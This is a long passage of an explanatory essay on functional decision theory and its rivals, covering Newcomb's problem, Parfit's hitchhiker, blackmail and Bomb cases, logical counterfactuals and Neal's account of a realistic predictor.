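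The smoking gene doesn't compute anything about your decision, so there is no arrow from the function's output to the cancer. Your credence in cancer is therefore the same for both acts, and smoking is better by 1, as under CDT. Gibbard and Harper had argued that nobody could consistently one-box and smoke, because in both problems your act doesn't affect the more important outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a causal theorist, if offered the chance before the prediction, would gladly bind herself to one-box, since that makes a full box more likely, but would never bind herself to abstain from smoking, since that does nothing for her health. Even she therefore has reason to care about a difference between the two problems. She can reply that the difference matters only before the prediction is made.

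This simple calculation leaves out the gene's possible effect on people's desires. If the gene makes people want to smoke, those with and without it run the decision function on different inputs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's full version, you can't tell whether you have the gene. Setting the output for people who like smoking doesn't change your credence p that you have it. It adds the value of smoking, $1,000, only if you have the gene, so smoking is better by $1,000p. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the case is contrived and unfair to EDT. In a population of evidentialists nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the gene.

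### Transparent boxes and the hitchhiker

FDT differs from both CDT and EDT when you can see what the predictor has done. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts in the million if and only if she expects you to one-box on seeing it. If you see that both boxes are full, you should take both under CDT and EDT, but only the one with the million under FDT.

Under FDT, you set what your function returns when the input is "full". That output affects the prediction, and so affects whether you see a full second box. If the second box is empty, your act depends instead on what the function returns for "empty", and you take the $1,000.

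| Output on seeing a full box | Predictor right (0.99) | Predictor wrong (0.01) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Box full, you get $1,000,000 | Box empty, you get $1,000 | 990,010 |
| Two-box | Box empty, you get $1,000 | Box full, you get $1,001,000 | 11,000 |

Functional decision theory therefore recommends leaving the $1,000. Oddly, the calculation gives weight to the possibility that the other box is empty, even though you can see that it is full.

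Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to the city only if she believes that you will pay her $1,000 once you arrive. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Let death be worth −1,000,000. Once you are safe in the city, paying only loses you money, so you should refuse under both CDT and EDT. You can foresee this in the desert, so the driver will probably catch you lying and leave you there. FDT compares what the two outputs would bring you overall:

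- Paying: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990
- Refusing: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

Many people who would take both transparent boxes think you should pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the wording explains the difference, since a hitchhiker who didn't pay would be betraying someone who saved her life. They argue that people who follow CDT or EDT would bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000 if they could. They also think that if it's rational to bind yourself to do something, it's rational to act as though you had. A two-boxer can accept the first claim and reject the second, because a binding promise changes what you can do later only if you made it.

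### How Yudkowsky and Soares explain the rivals' mistakes

"Functional Decision Theory" argues that EDT goes wrong by treating conditionals as counterfactuals. Suppose a sensible person can take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you learn that she took the $1, you might guess that somebody nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she in fact took the $100, taking the $1 instead would just have left her poorer. Now suppose you face the same choice, and a cosmic ray very occasionally makes you do the opposite of what you would have done, after which you need a $1,000 check-up. If you are nearly certain that you will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray has hit you. EDT therefore values taking the $100 at 100 − 1,000 = −900 dollars, so you take the $1, as you expected.

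Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a more costly example. An automated stock trader thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and who can predict the trader perfectly, sends a message asking for $100 million. She sends it only if there is no scandal and the trader will pay, or there is a scandal and the trader won't. She explains all this in the message. Once the message arrives, refusing means there is a scandal and paying means there isn't, so under EDT the trader should pay. The average losses, in millions of dollars, are:

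- A trader that pays: 0.004 × 150 + 0.996 × 100 = 100.2
- A trader that refuses: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

Paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal, and CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the tickle defence doesn't help EDT in a version about termites, because an evidentialist with perfect self-knowledge still pays. This makes the case better evidence against EDT than the smoking gene, though an evidentialist who chose her policy before any message arrived would also refuse.

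Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT relies on interventions that couldn't occur. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is perfect, a two-boxer who says that one-boxing would have got her nothing is imagining a mistake that the predictor couldn't make. They compare this to supposing that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

They think the mistake shows most clearly in Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper. Death has perfectly predicted whether you will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he will be waiting wherever you go. Survival is worth 1,000,000 and fleeing costs 1,000. Under FDT, you stay and save the 1,000. Under CDT, confidence that you will stay is a reason to flee, and confidence that you will flee is a reason to stay. On James Joyce's version of CDT, deliberation settles when your credence in staying is 0.5005:

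- Staying: 0.4995 × 1,000,000 = 499,500
- Fleeing: 0.5005 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 499,500

Someone now offers you, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. Letting it decide gives you an even chance of survival, worth 500,000 − 500 = 499,500. That is no more than the figure you already have, so under CDT you turn the coin down, even though you are certain to die without it.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz denies that CDT requires you to suppose anything impossible. When you ask what would happen if you one-boxed, you suppose that your decision function returns one-boxing and that the predictor got it wrong. This doesn't require separating your act from your decision. He is right if the predictor is fallible. Even if it is perfect, the supposition contradicts a stipulation of the story, not a law of arithmetic. FDT has more trouble here, because a function can't return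 anything other than what it does return. The random coin case doesn't depend on this dispute, although Schwarz says that most causal theorists wouldn't accept that CDT goes wrong in such cases.

### Two ingredients

Soares and Fallenstein present logical counterfactuals and policy selection as two separate insights. With logical counterfactuals, a change in your decision carries over to everything that computes the same function. With policy selection, you choose how to respond to each possible observation, without first ruling out the possibilities that your actual observations exclude. Discussions of FDT often conflate the two because its formula includes both.

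You can see what each contributes by removing the other. Suppose first that you accept logical dependence but update on what you see. You would one-box in the standard Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the opaque box are hidden, and stay silent in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself. But if the box were transparent and you saw that it was full, you would still take both. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that Yudkowsky's theory solves, but it doesn't show the calculation. It also credits Nesov and Dai with possibly solving a further problem through their updateless theory.

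In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends policy-based causal decision theory, which evaluates policies without using logical dependence. It keeps CDT's causal notion of dependence but doesn't condition on certain observations. As with updateless CDT, if the predictor can physically read your policy, you have a reason to one-box with either kind of box, but not to stay silent against a distant copy.

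| Case | Logical dependence with updating | A policy without logical dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | One-box |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Stay silent | Confess |
| Transparent boxes | Two-box | One-box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Pay |

Only the prisoner's dilemma requires logical dependence, and only the last three cases require you to set aside what you have observed. A case would require both if the transparent box held the million only when an exact copy of you, shown two full boxes in another room, left the $1,000 behind. Anyone who updates on what they see will take both boxes, and so will anyone whose policy has no link to the copy's.

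Choosing a whole policy is also slightly different from not updating. FDT's published formula picks one output for one observation, as Dai's first version did. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that ranks complete policies, which gives different advice only in certain problems with several agents. Suppose one copy of you sees the number 1 and another sees 2, and both win a prize only if one says "A" and the other says "B". If you choose only the output for 1, you have to guess what the copy that sees 2 will say. Dai's later version avoids the guess by finding the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs, then looking up the output for the input you received. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) gives the formula.

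### Schwarz's objection

Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, mainly objects that FDT judges a choice by how well people disposed to make it tend to do, including in situations that the chooser is not in. Suppose a blackmailer could ruin you, and you can stop her for good by paying $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to your choice, since you are already being blackmailed.

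A similar case from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how far they accept this consequence. The blackmailer wants $1,000, and refusing will cost you $1,000,000. She blackmails everyone who would pay, and mistakenly blackmails 0.09% of those who wouldn't. People who would pay lose $1,000 each, and people who wouldn't lose an average of $900. So you should refuse even after you receive the letter, when you know that she has made a mistake and that you will lose the $1,000,000. If her error rate were above 0.1%, you should pay.

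Schwarz's Procreation case targets logical dependence, whereas the previous objection concerns the refusal to update. You are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make you miserable. You have reason to think your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. You would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, your father would probably have had none and you would not exist, so FDT recommends having a child. People who follow FDT in this situation have worse lives than people who follow CDT, who stay childless.

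A commenter on Schwarz's review replied that the cases in which FDT does badly can't arise if the predictors are infallible. If they are fallible, the commenter added, such cases are rarer than those in which FDT does well, so its followers still do better overall. The same commenter thought that Procreation leads to a regress, because your father's choice depended on his father's, and so on. A LessWrong user argued that a predictor has to consider what you would do before deciding whether to blackmail you, so the "you" holding the blackmail letter may exist only in her reasoning, and your refusal may keep the real you from getting it.

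Schwarz answers that he meant all his cases to involve fallible prediction, and that he is sure he is real. He grants that selfish people who follow FDT often do better on average across a population, but he would rather test a theory by how well people do in each decision problem once they are in it, however they got there. By that standard, someone who sees a full transparent box does better by taking both boxes. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one. The commenter's averages show that a disposition to refuse blackmail can be worth having. That makes a particular refusal rational only if a good disposition makes the acts it produces rational, which Schwarz denies. He also thinks an engineer could get many of the same benefits by building a causal decision-maker proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in.

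Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how you behave in the problem itself. They limit the claim to fair problems because someone could always punish people for following FDT. Schwarz replies that each side will understand "depends" differently. If evidential dependence counts, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because your payoff depends on the contents of a box that you can no longer affect.

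## Whether logical dependence is a kind of causation

FDT's supporters disagree about whether it is a causal theory. Soares and Levinstein contrast logical reasons with causal ones, and another defender insists that no causal arrow runs between two calculators that both answer 4 to 2 + 2. But the 2026 version of the Alignment Forum's article on CDT calls FDT "a decision theory and a causal one", on the grounds that FDT uses the same kind of intervention as CDT, at a different point, and then follows only the consequences downstream of that point. The article warns that calling FDT a version of CDT would still confuse most people, because the two often recommend different choices. It also reports that most supporters expect the finished theory to rely on some new kind of counterfactual, though Wei Dai suspects that an improved form of EDT would be a better foundation.

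Schwarz points out that if FDT evaluates an act by what would happen if you did it, then FDT is a special case of CDT as Gibbard and Harper, Sobel and Joyce understood it, with unusual views about which counterfactuals are true. But the blackmail case shows that FDT must consider more than this. Refusing is good there because it makes blackmail less likely, so most of its value comes from situations in which nobody threatens you and you never refuse anything. Under FDT, you therefore suppose that a function has a different output. Whether the theory is causal depends on whether that output causes the things that depend on it, which you can test against four marks of ordinary causation: direction, response to intervention, a connecting physical process, and usefulness for control.

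### Direction and intervention

Causation normally runs one way, but two copies in separate cells depend on each other equally. FDT's graph avoids this problem by drawing arrows from the function's output to each copy and none between the copies. One critic replies that these arrows point the wrong way. A machine computes addition because of what its circuits would do with each pair of numbers, so the physical facts determine which function describes it. The critic partly exempts code that a programmer writes to compute squares, because the function came first, but evolution didn't start with a decision function and build your brain to implement it.

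A defender of the view that logical dependence is a kind of causation can appeal to the order of explanation. A working calculator shows 7336 because that is the sum, not the other way around. This asymmetry is real, but it doesn't make the dependence causal, because pure mathematics has similar asymmetries without causation. For example, exactly two pairs of a positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 differ by 2 (3 and 5, and 27 and 25). This is true partly because 27 − 25 = 2, but the subtraction fact doesn't cause it.

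Logical dependence is less like causation when it comes to intervention. If you rewire the Paris calculator to show 3159, the Tokyo calculator still shows 7336. If someone forces your hand onto the "confess" button, your copy's hand doesn't move. To change both copies' choices, you would have to change what their function returns, and nobody can do that. You can change which function your brain computes, but the old function still returns what it always did. Someone who counts logical dependence as causation can reply that the do-operator is only arithmetic and doesn't require the intervention to be possible. But you can usually check a causal calculation by intervening on something similar, and there is no such check for the output of a function.

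The researcher Abram Demski thinks the evidence could look different to the agent making the choice. Replying to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), by the philosopher William MacAskill, he imagines a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. Whenever the robot stays silent, so does the simulation. Demski suggests that the robot would find it easier to infer that it controls the simulation than to work out that the two run on separate computers. But the robot's experiments always vary both machines at once. It could test for causation by letting a coin decide its choice, without giving the simulation access to that coin. Their choices would then stop matching.

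### A connecting process and control

Ordinary causes usually reach their effects through a physical process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy denies that one psychological twin's cooperation causes the other's, noting that they have no contact. A function has no location, so it can't send either twin a signal. The copying process connects two copies to a shared past, but this makes it a common cause of their choices. Calculators built independently agree without a common cause.

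The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that you can have control without any such process. In his example, you are a deterministic piece of software that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy you perfectly, move the copy too far away for light to carry news of your choice in time, and give you both identical inputs, including a whiteboard and markers. Each of you can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000. If you are 99% confident that the copy will take the $1,000, taking it is worth $11,000 under CDT and sending the million is worth $10,000. But you know that you will actually get $1,000,000 if you send and $1,000 if you don't.

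In Carlsmith's example, whatever you write on your whiteboard also appears on your copy's. If someone offered you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you would fail. He concludes that, for practical purposes, you control what the copy does.

Carlsmith extends this to the past. Suppose your program and your state on Monday together determine what you choose on Friday. By choosing, you settle what that Monday state was always going to produce, and you could check this by running a backup from Monday. You don't change the past from one thing into another, but he points out that in a deterministic world you can't change the future in that sense either, and people still think they control it.

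This case is the best evidence for treating logical dependence like causation, though your control over the copy is limited. You can't make the copy do anything you don't do yourself, and it controls you exactly as much as you control it. Carlsmith also doesn't conclude that FDT is right. Under EDT you should send the million too, so the case counts against standard CDT but doesn't show that a logical relation matters beyond the evidence your choice provides.

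*Operationalizing FDT*, a recent attempt to make the theory precise, includes a similar case with smaller sums. Someone runs three identical, deterministic copies of you, and each can press a button. Every press costs you $1, and you get $1,000 if at least two copies press. If all three press, you gain $997. Under standard CDT, you hold the other two copies' choices fixed. Those two are certain to match each other, so your press never raises the number from one to two and only costs you $1.

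In the Alignment Forum's less tidy example, two instances of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, play a single prisoner's dilemma, and each knows that most instances choose alike after similar reasoning. Under standard CDT each should confess, because its output can't physically affect the other's. But their choices are only likely to match, and part of the agreement might come from inclinations that both acquired in training. If those inclinations work like the smoking gene, they shouldn't count under FDT. You would then have to separate the agreement they produce from the agreement that comes from the reasoning itself, which you can't do just by knowing how often the instances agree.

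Dependence between copies can therefore guide a choice as causation does, but it has none of the other three marks of causation. Calling FDT causal is harmless if the word describes only the form of its calculation.

### Supposing a false mathematical fact

FDT also needs logical counterfactuals, which say what would be true if a mathematical or logical fact were otherwise, and there is no agreed theory of them. Suppose your decision function in fact returns "one-box". To consider two-boxing, you suppose that it returns "two-box" instead. Ordinary logic then lets you derive anything you like:

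1. The function returns "one-box". (This is a mathematical fact.)
2. The function doesn't return "one-box". (This follows from your supposition.)
3. Either the function returns "one-box" or the opaque box is full. (This follows from 1.)
4. The opaque box is full. (This follows from 2 and 3.)

You could just as well derive that the box is empty or, in Schwarz's example, that it contains a round square. To avoid this, you would have to give up step 1 while keeping the rest of arithmetic, which entails step 1. Schwarz points out that your credences would then not be probabilities, because you would be certain of some axioms and also certain that something they entail is false.

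It is also unclear how much else should change. Your function returns other outputs in other decision problems, and if those could change too, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. MacAskill adds that the laws of nature rely on mathematics, so the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336 may contain no atoms and nothing of value.

Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask you to suppose something possible, such as that you are the kind of agent who two-boxes. This would preserve the link to a predictor who has read your disposition. But it is close to setting the disposition in an ordinary causal graph, and it wouldn't obviously link you to a similar agent built independently on the other side of the universe.

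Demski answers the point about probabilities with logical induction, a method of assigning credences to mathematical statements before you have proved or disproved them. These credences don't have to respect every entailment. He admits that the method has so far produced only something close to EDT's conditional credences, and that defining logical counterfactuals is a grave difficulty. But he thinks the rival theories share this difficulty, because if physics is mathematics, a causal theorist who supposes a different physical event is also supposing a different mathematical fact. A commenter objected that you can ask what would happen if you suddenly changed the state of a physical system. That seems right, because the equations for a system allow many starting states, whereas a function has only one output for each input.

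### A logical do-operator

*Operationalizing FDT* starts with a graph that includes logical facts and examines what it means to set one of them. In such a graph, you can already have observed something downstream of your act, which normally can't happen under CDT because everything downstream lies in the future. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, an arrow runs from "my algorithm pays" to the rescue, and you have already observed the rescue by the time you reach the city.

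Suppose the rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. If you keep the observation that you were rescued, paying is worth 999 and refusing is worth 1,000, so you refuse. If you forget it, paying is still worth 999 but refusing is worth 0, so you pay. To get FDT's usual advice, you therefore have to forget what you have observed downstream of the decision. Whether to cut the arrows into the decision as well is a separate choice.

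| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the incoming arrows | Refuse to pay the driver | Pay the driver |
| Leave the incoming arrows | Refuse to pay the driver (this is EDT) | Pay the driver |

The two versions that pay the driver differ in another case. Suppose that early in life you found a proof that either you will die soon or you will burn $10, but not both, although no arrow runs from burning the money to your survival. You keep the $10 if you cut the incoming arrows, but burn it if you leave them, because burning it is evidence that you will not die soon. The post does not settle which version is better. The version that leaves the arrows is a form of EDT that discards some observations, so even this attempt leaves open whether FDT should be a causal theory.

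The author defines the arrows using conditional independence, as with ordinary causal graphs. But facts you already know have credences of 0 or 1, and these don't show the patterns you need. You would have to go back to a state in which you didn't know them. Another proposal is to compare proofs. If L(A) is the length of the shortest proof of A, then A and B are dependent when

L(A & B) < L(A) + L(B)

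which means, roughly, that their proofs share some steps. A commenter noted that this can't represent negative dependence, because having a proof of A never makes B harder to prove. The inequality is also the same whichever fact you put first, so it can't by itself give the arrows a direction.

The full procedure begins with an intuitive guess at the graph, which you revise until it fits the independencies. The author thinks a proper version would not need the guess. Since several graphs can fit the same independencies, the guess may determine the direction of some arrows.

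### What counts as running the same function

You also need to know which physical systems to connect to the function. MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same there as here, the foreign machine computes the negative of each sum, but if people there use it to mark positive numbers, both machines compute the same function. MacAskill thinks only interpretation can decide which function it computes, so there is no fact about whether a predictor ran your function. If any mapping from physical states to steps of a computation is good enough, part of the US economy might happen to run your decision function, and you would have to imagine the economy changing with your choice.

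Demski agrees that a good account must exclude the economy, but he thinks we need such an account anyway, because whether an organism is suffering seems to depend on which computations are taking place in it. Another defender proposes a test: two systems run the same function if learning one's output helps you work out the other's. The test handles the minus signs, because you can convert one display into the other. But it relies on an evidential relation, so a defender who uses it has to explain why other evidence, such as the evidence your act gives about your genes, doesn't count.

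MacAskill also asks how similar a predictor's reasoning must be to yours. The predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and she needs to do only slightly better than chance. On the most natural reading of FDT, he argues, you should then two-box, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. Demski is willing to accept two-boxing when the prediction is so crude. He also suggests that weaker links are possible. Suppose a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this is connected with why they, and you, two-box. If you suppose that you one-box, you may have to suppose that they do too, though this may not be enough to change the prediction. MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

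If dependence is all or nothing, FDT's advice can also change abruptly. Suppose a gene causes people to one-box and also causes money to appear in the box. Under FDT you should two-box. Now suppose someone reads the gene and fills the box accordingly, and this person gradually becomes more like a full predictor. At some point you should switch to one-boxing. Demski answers that any theory that picks the option with the highest total has such switching points. But a small change in your credences normally changes CDT's totals only slightly, whereas FDT's value for one-boxing would jump when a new arrow appeared. Allowing degrees of dependence would remove the jump, if someone could say how to measure them.

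### The Bomb case

MacAskill also objects to FDT's advice itself with this case. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will respond to your choice.

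Under CDT and EDT you pay the $100. Under FDT you take Left. If D is how bad burning to death is for you, in dollars, the expected costs of the two outputs are:

- Left: D / 10²⁴
- Right: 100

Left is therefore better unless D is more than 10²⁶. This verdict violates a principle MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what each act would bring you, you should choose the one that brings you most.

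Demski replies that someone who would take Left will almost certainly never see a bomb. He compares the objector to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the gambler can no longer withdraw the bet, while you can still take Right.

MacAskill has a weaker argument about sandwiches, in which you expected to prefer avocado to hummus but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. He thinks you would choose avocado if you followed a theory that relies on your earlier credences. Demski points out that, even by those credences, the best policy was to choose whichever you turned out to prefer.

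Another commenter asks what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb and you see one, you know the predictor made a mistake, and you can take Right under FDT too. If it saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. Someone who cares about the real person would take Left in case she is the simulation. Someone who cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is, should take Right, because the simulation will end whatever it chooses. The commenter thinks updateless theories can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, so the objection succeeds for people who have it.

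However, the Bomb case is weak evidence about logical dependence. Under FDT, you take Left because you don't update on seeing the bomb. If you accept the link with the simulation but do update, you take Right.

### The charge of unstated metaphysics

In *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), a similar case supports the charge that FDT relies on unstated claims about what exists. A near-perfect predictor threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless you pay $100. Making the threat costs him a little, so he threatens only people he expects to pay. Causal theorists can agree that you should make yourself into someone who refuses, if you have the chance. But suppose you are an AI that faces the threat as soon as someone switches you on. The author sees three ways to make sense of refusing:

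- Other branches of reality exist, and by refusing you prevent the blackmail there.
- By refusing, you make your present reality impossible, so that the blackmail never happened.
- You may be an abstract computation that determines whether the blackmail happens in the physical world.

The author is sympathetic to these ideas and argues in the series *Decision theory and metaphysics* that the metaphysics FDT needs is true, but objects that Yudkowsky and Soares present the theory as if it needed none.

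Some commenters replied that you can use a model without believing that everything in it exists. For example, you can assign a probability to rain without believing in a branch of reality where it rains. One commenter suggested that refusing is right simply because it belongs to the most successful strategy. The author asked how that strategy succeeds for the AI already facing the threat, since refusing will only leave it worse off. You could answer that you care about the cases where nobody threatens you, whether or not they are real, but the author doubts that anyone cares about things they don't believe are real.

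Another commenter compared refusing the blackmailer to folding in poker after rolling a die to decide whether to raise or fold. Game theorists recommend following the die without mentioning other realities. But when it is optimal to randomize against an opponent who is also playing optimally, both options have the same expected value, so you are no worse off folding than raising, whereas if you refuse the blackmailer, your secret gets out.

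Wei Dai agreed that FDT's presentation had played down the metaphysics. In his own 2009 post, he had openly allowed that all mathematical structures might exist, or that we might care about them even if they don't. If all possible worlds exist, you have a reason not to disregard those that your observations rule out. But Dai sees no similar support for logical counterfactuals, because it seems to make no sense for impossible worlds to exist too. Even if the existence of all possible worlds justifies not updating on observations, we would still need a separate account of what would follow if a function returned an output it can't return.

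## How the predictor works and when the causal facts are in dispute

People who argue about Newcomb's problem can disagree about what causes what in the story as well as about what "cause" means. Two philosophers with the same definition of causal influence will give different advice if one suspects that the contents of the opaque box can be changed through a trapdoor after the choice. Nozick's story doesn't explain how the being predicts so well, and what you should do under standard CDT depends on the explanation.

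| How the predictor succeeds | What causes what | Advice of standard CDT |
|---|---|---|
| It removes the money if you take both boxes | Act → contents | One-box |
| Your choice affects the past | Act → prediction → contents | One-box |
| It hypnotizes you into doing what it predicted | Prediction → act | Two-box, if you can |
| It reads an earlier state of your brain | Brain state → act; brain state → prediction | Two-box |
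| It has statistics about people like you | Shared background → act; shared background → statistics → prediction | Two-box |
| It simulates your thoughts | Simulated act → prediction | One-box, if you may be the simulation and care what the real participant gets |

### Tricks, hypnosis and character

Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, went through many of these mechanisms. In one, the predictor always fills the closed box, then empties it through a hidden trapdoor if the player reaches for both boxes. Taking both would then cause the player to lose the large prize, so CDT favours one-boxing.

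Even a slight suspicion of trickery is enough to justify one-boxing under CDT. Let t be your credence that there is a trapdoor. With the original prizes, one-boxing gains you $999,000 if there is one and costs you $1,000 if there isn't, so you should one-box whenever t is above 0.001. Someone who one-boxes because the story sounds too strange to be true may therefore be following CDT, but she is not accepting the story as Nozick told it.

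Backward causation would also favor one-boxing. Leslie points out that no paradox would remain if you knew that one-boxing caused the earlier prediction. Nozick excluded this possibility. Craig reports that Nozick thought that if the predictor could see your choice as a bystander sees it, there would be "no problem" and you should one-box. Mackie agreed that backward causation would justify one-boxing but called it an extravagant assumption. Craig denies that foreknowledge requires backward causation.

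If the seer uses hypnosis, the prediction causes the choice. He decides what to put in the box and then makes the player choose accordingly. Taking both boxes would pay more, but the player can't follow advice to do so unless he can break free of the hypnosis. Advice is also useless if the seer reads the player's character infallibly and that character determines the choice, though the player might have had good reason earlier in life to become a one-boxer. If the seer is fallible, the best character would be one that fools him, that of a player who sincerely intends to one-box but gives in to temptation at the last minute and takes both boxes.

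Mackie concluded that the situation Nozick intended "simply cannot occur". Each mechanism conflicts with something readers naturally assume, such as that the player still has a real choice, that the choice doesn't affect the contents, or that the seer's success isn't luck. But he was considering a seer who is almost never wrong. A brain scan that correctly predicted most people's choices would be consistent with all three assumptions.

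If the predictor scans your brain before you have decided, you should two-box under standard CDT, because nothing you do afterwards affects the scan. Neal mentions a proposal to detect decisions from electrical activity in the brain 350 to 400 milliseconds before people become aware of them. If the device picked up the decision itself, however, deciding to one-box would cause the favourable prediction, much as in Spohn's argument, and a causal theorist should decide to one-box. Neal dismisses the proposal because less than half a second between prediction and choice leaves no time to deliberate.

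### A predictor that could exist today

Ahmed has written that no real person will ever face Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has challenged anyone who disagrees to describe a realistic case in full. Neal takes up the challenge. EDT and CDT conflict as soon as accuracy exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor doesn't have to be nearly perfect. It could work like this:

1. Sort people into groups by ordinary facts, such as where they were born, how tall they are and whether they have taken a philosophy course.
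2. Put a sample from each group in front of the boxes. Convince them, with faked evidence if necessary, that the predictor has some accuracy R.
3. Count how many people in each group take one box, and work out whether those proportions would allow predictions of accuracy R.
4. If they wouldn't, try a lower R on a new sample, until the accuracy people believe in is one the predictor can achieve.
5. Run the real game at that accuracy.

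Some deception may still be necessary for the first real participants, but later ones can rely on a genuine record. Neal admits that practical, ethical and financial obstacles make it unlikely that anyone will do this, but he claims that it needs no new technology.

He illustrates the method with invented figures. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% would one-box, and 20% belong to a group in which 55% would. If the predictor always predicts the majority choice in a person's group, it is correct for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate for both, it has to randomize, predicting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It is then correct for 77% of each.

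There is a little evidence from real choices. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people, falsely, that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers about prisoner's dilemmas. The stakes were around a dollar, and 65% took one box. Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule using those earlier answers that would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because the psychologists chose the rule and tested it using the same 40 people.

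Even when the predictor is accurate, what you know about yourself can remove the conflict between EDT and CDT. Neal discusses a story in which a contestant knows that the predictor asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student. If she also knows that nearly all such students two-box, she can tell before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so she should two-box under EDT too.

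If you don't know which group you belong to, and nothing else you know sets you apart, your choice is evidence about your group. In the example above, your credence that the prediction is correct is 0.77 whichever choice you make. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 770,000 and two-boxing 231,000. Before you choose, your credence that the box is full is about 0.31, so the causal values are about 311,000 for one-boxing and 312,000 for two-boxing.

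Neal considers private knowledge the biggest threat to his scenario. You might think of an unusual argument while deliberating and doubt that statistics about your group apply to you. In his calculations with an overall accuracy of 0.7, people who know such things about themselves often, but not always, arrive at a figure close to 0.7. In the most extreme example, someone in the smaller of two groups thinks the prediction is 77% likely to be correct if she one-boxes but 29% likely if she two-boxes. This violates Neal's condition that the two figures match, yet the theories still disagree. Her credence in a full box is 0.77 given one-boxing and 0.71 given two-boxing, and this difference of 0.06 is far above the 0.001 that EDT requires for one-boxing.

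### Why Neal would take both boxes

Neal's figures also show where the one-boxers' money comes from. In the 77% example, the average results for 1,000 participants would be roughly these:

| | One-boxers | Their average | Two-boxers | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 40 | $139,000 | 760 | $140,000 |
| Smaller group | 110 | $1,000,000 | 90 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 150 | $770,000 | 850 | $231,000 |

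One-boxers do much better overall, but within each group two-boxers get $1,000 more. As in Wells's eye-colour case, the overall gap arises because most one-boxers belong to the group whose boxes are always full. A one-boxer can still treat her choice as evidence about her group.

To persuade her, Neal builds up to Newcomb's problem from cases in which causal reasoning seems more natural. He starts with a version of the smoking case that blocks the tickle defence. Everyone has the same desire to smoke and the same beliefs about the risks, and a lesion causes cancer and makes people more likely to follow a decision rule that tells them to smoke. No craving reveals the lesion in advance, so choosing to smoke is evidence that you have it. Neal thinks you should still smoke, for the same reason as in the original case. If people who reason well happened to get cancer more often, reasoning badly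 wouldn't protect you.

Next comes what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one prediction for everybody. Suppose the participants are adults in Toronto, and you know that either 80% or 20% of them would one-box, with no idea which. The predictor knows, and it has filled every opaque box if one-boxers are the majority and none if they aren't. If you see yourself as a typical Torontonian, your own choice is evidence about the majority:

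Cr(full | one-box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Under EDT, one-boxing is therefore worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. But every opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the "Why aren't you rich?" objection to two-boxing does not apply. Two-boxers expect to be poor and one-boxers expect to be rich because each takes her own choice as a sign of what most people do.

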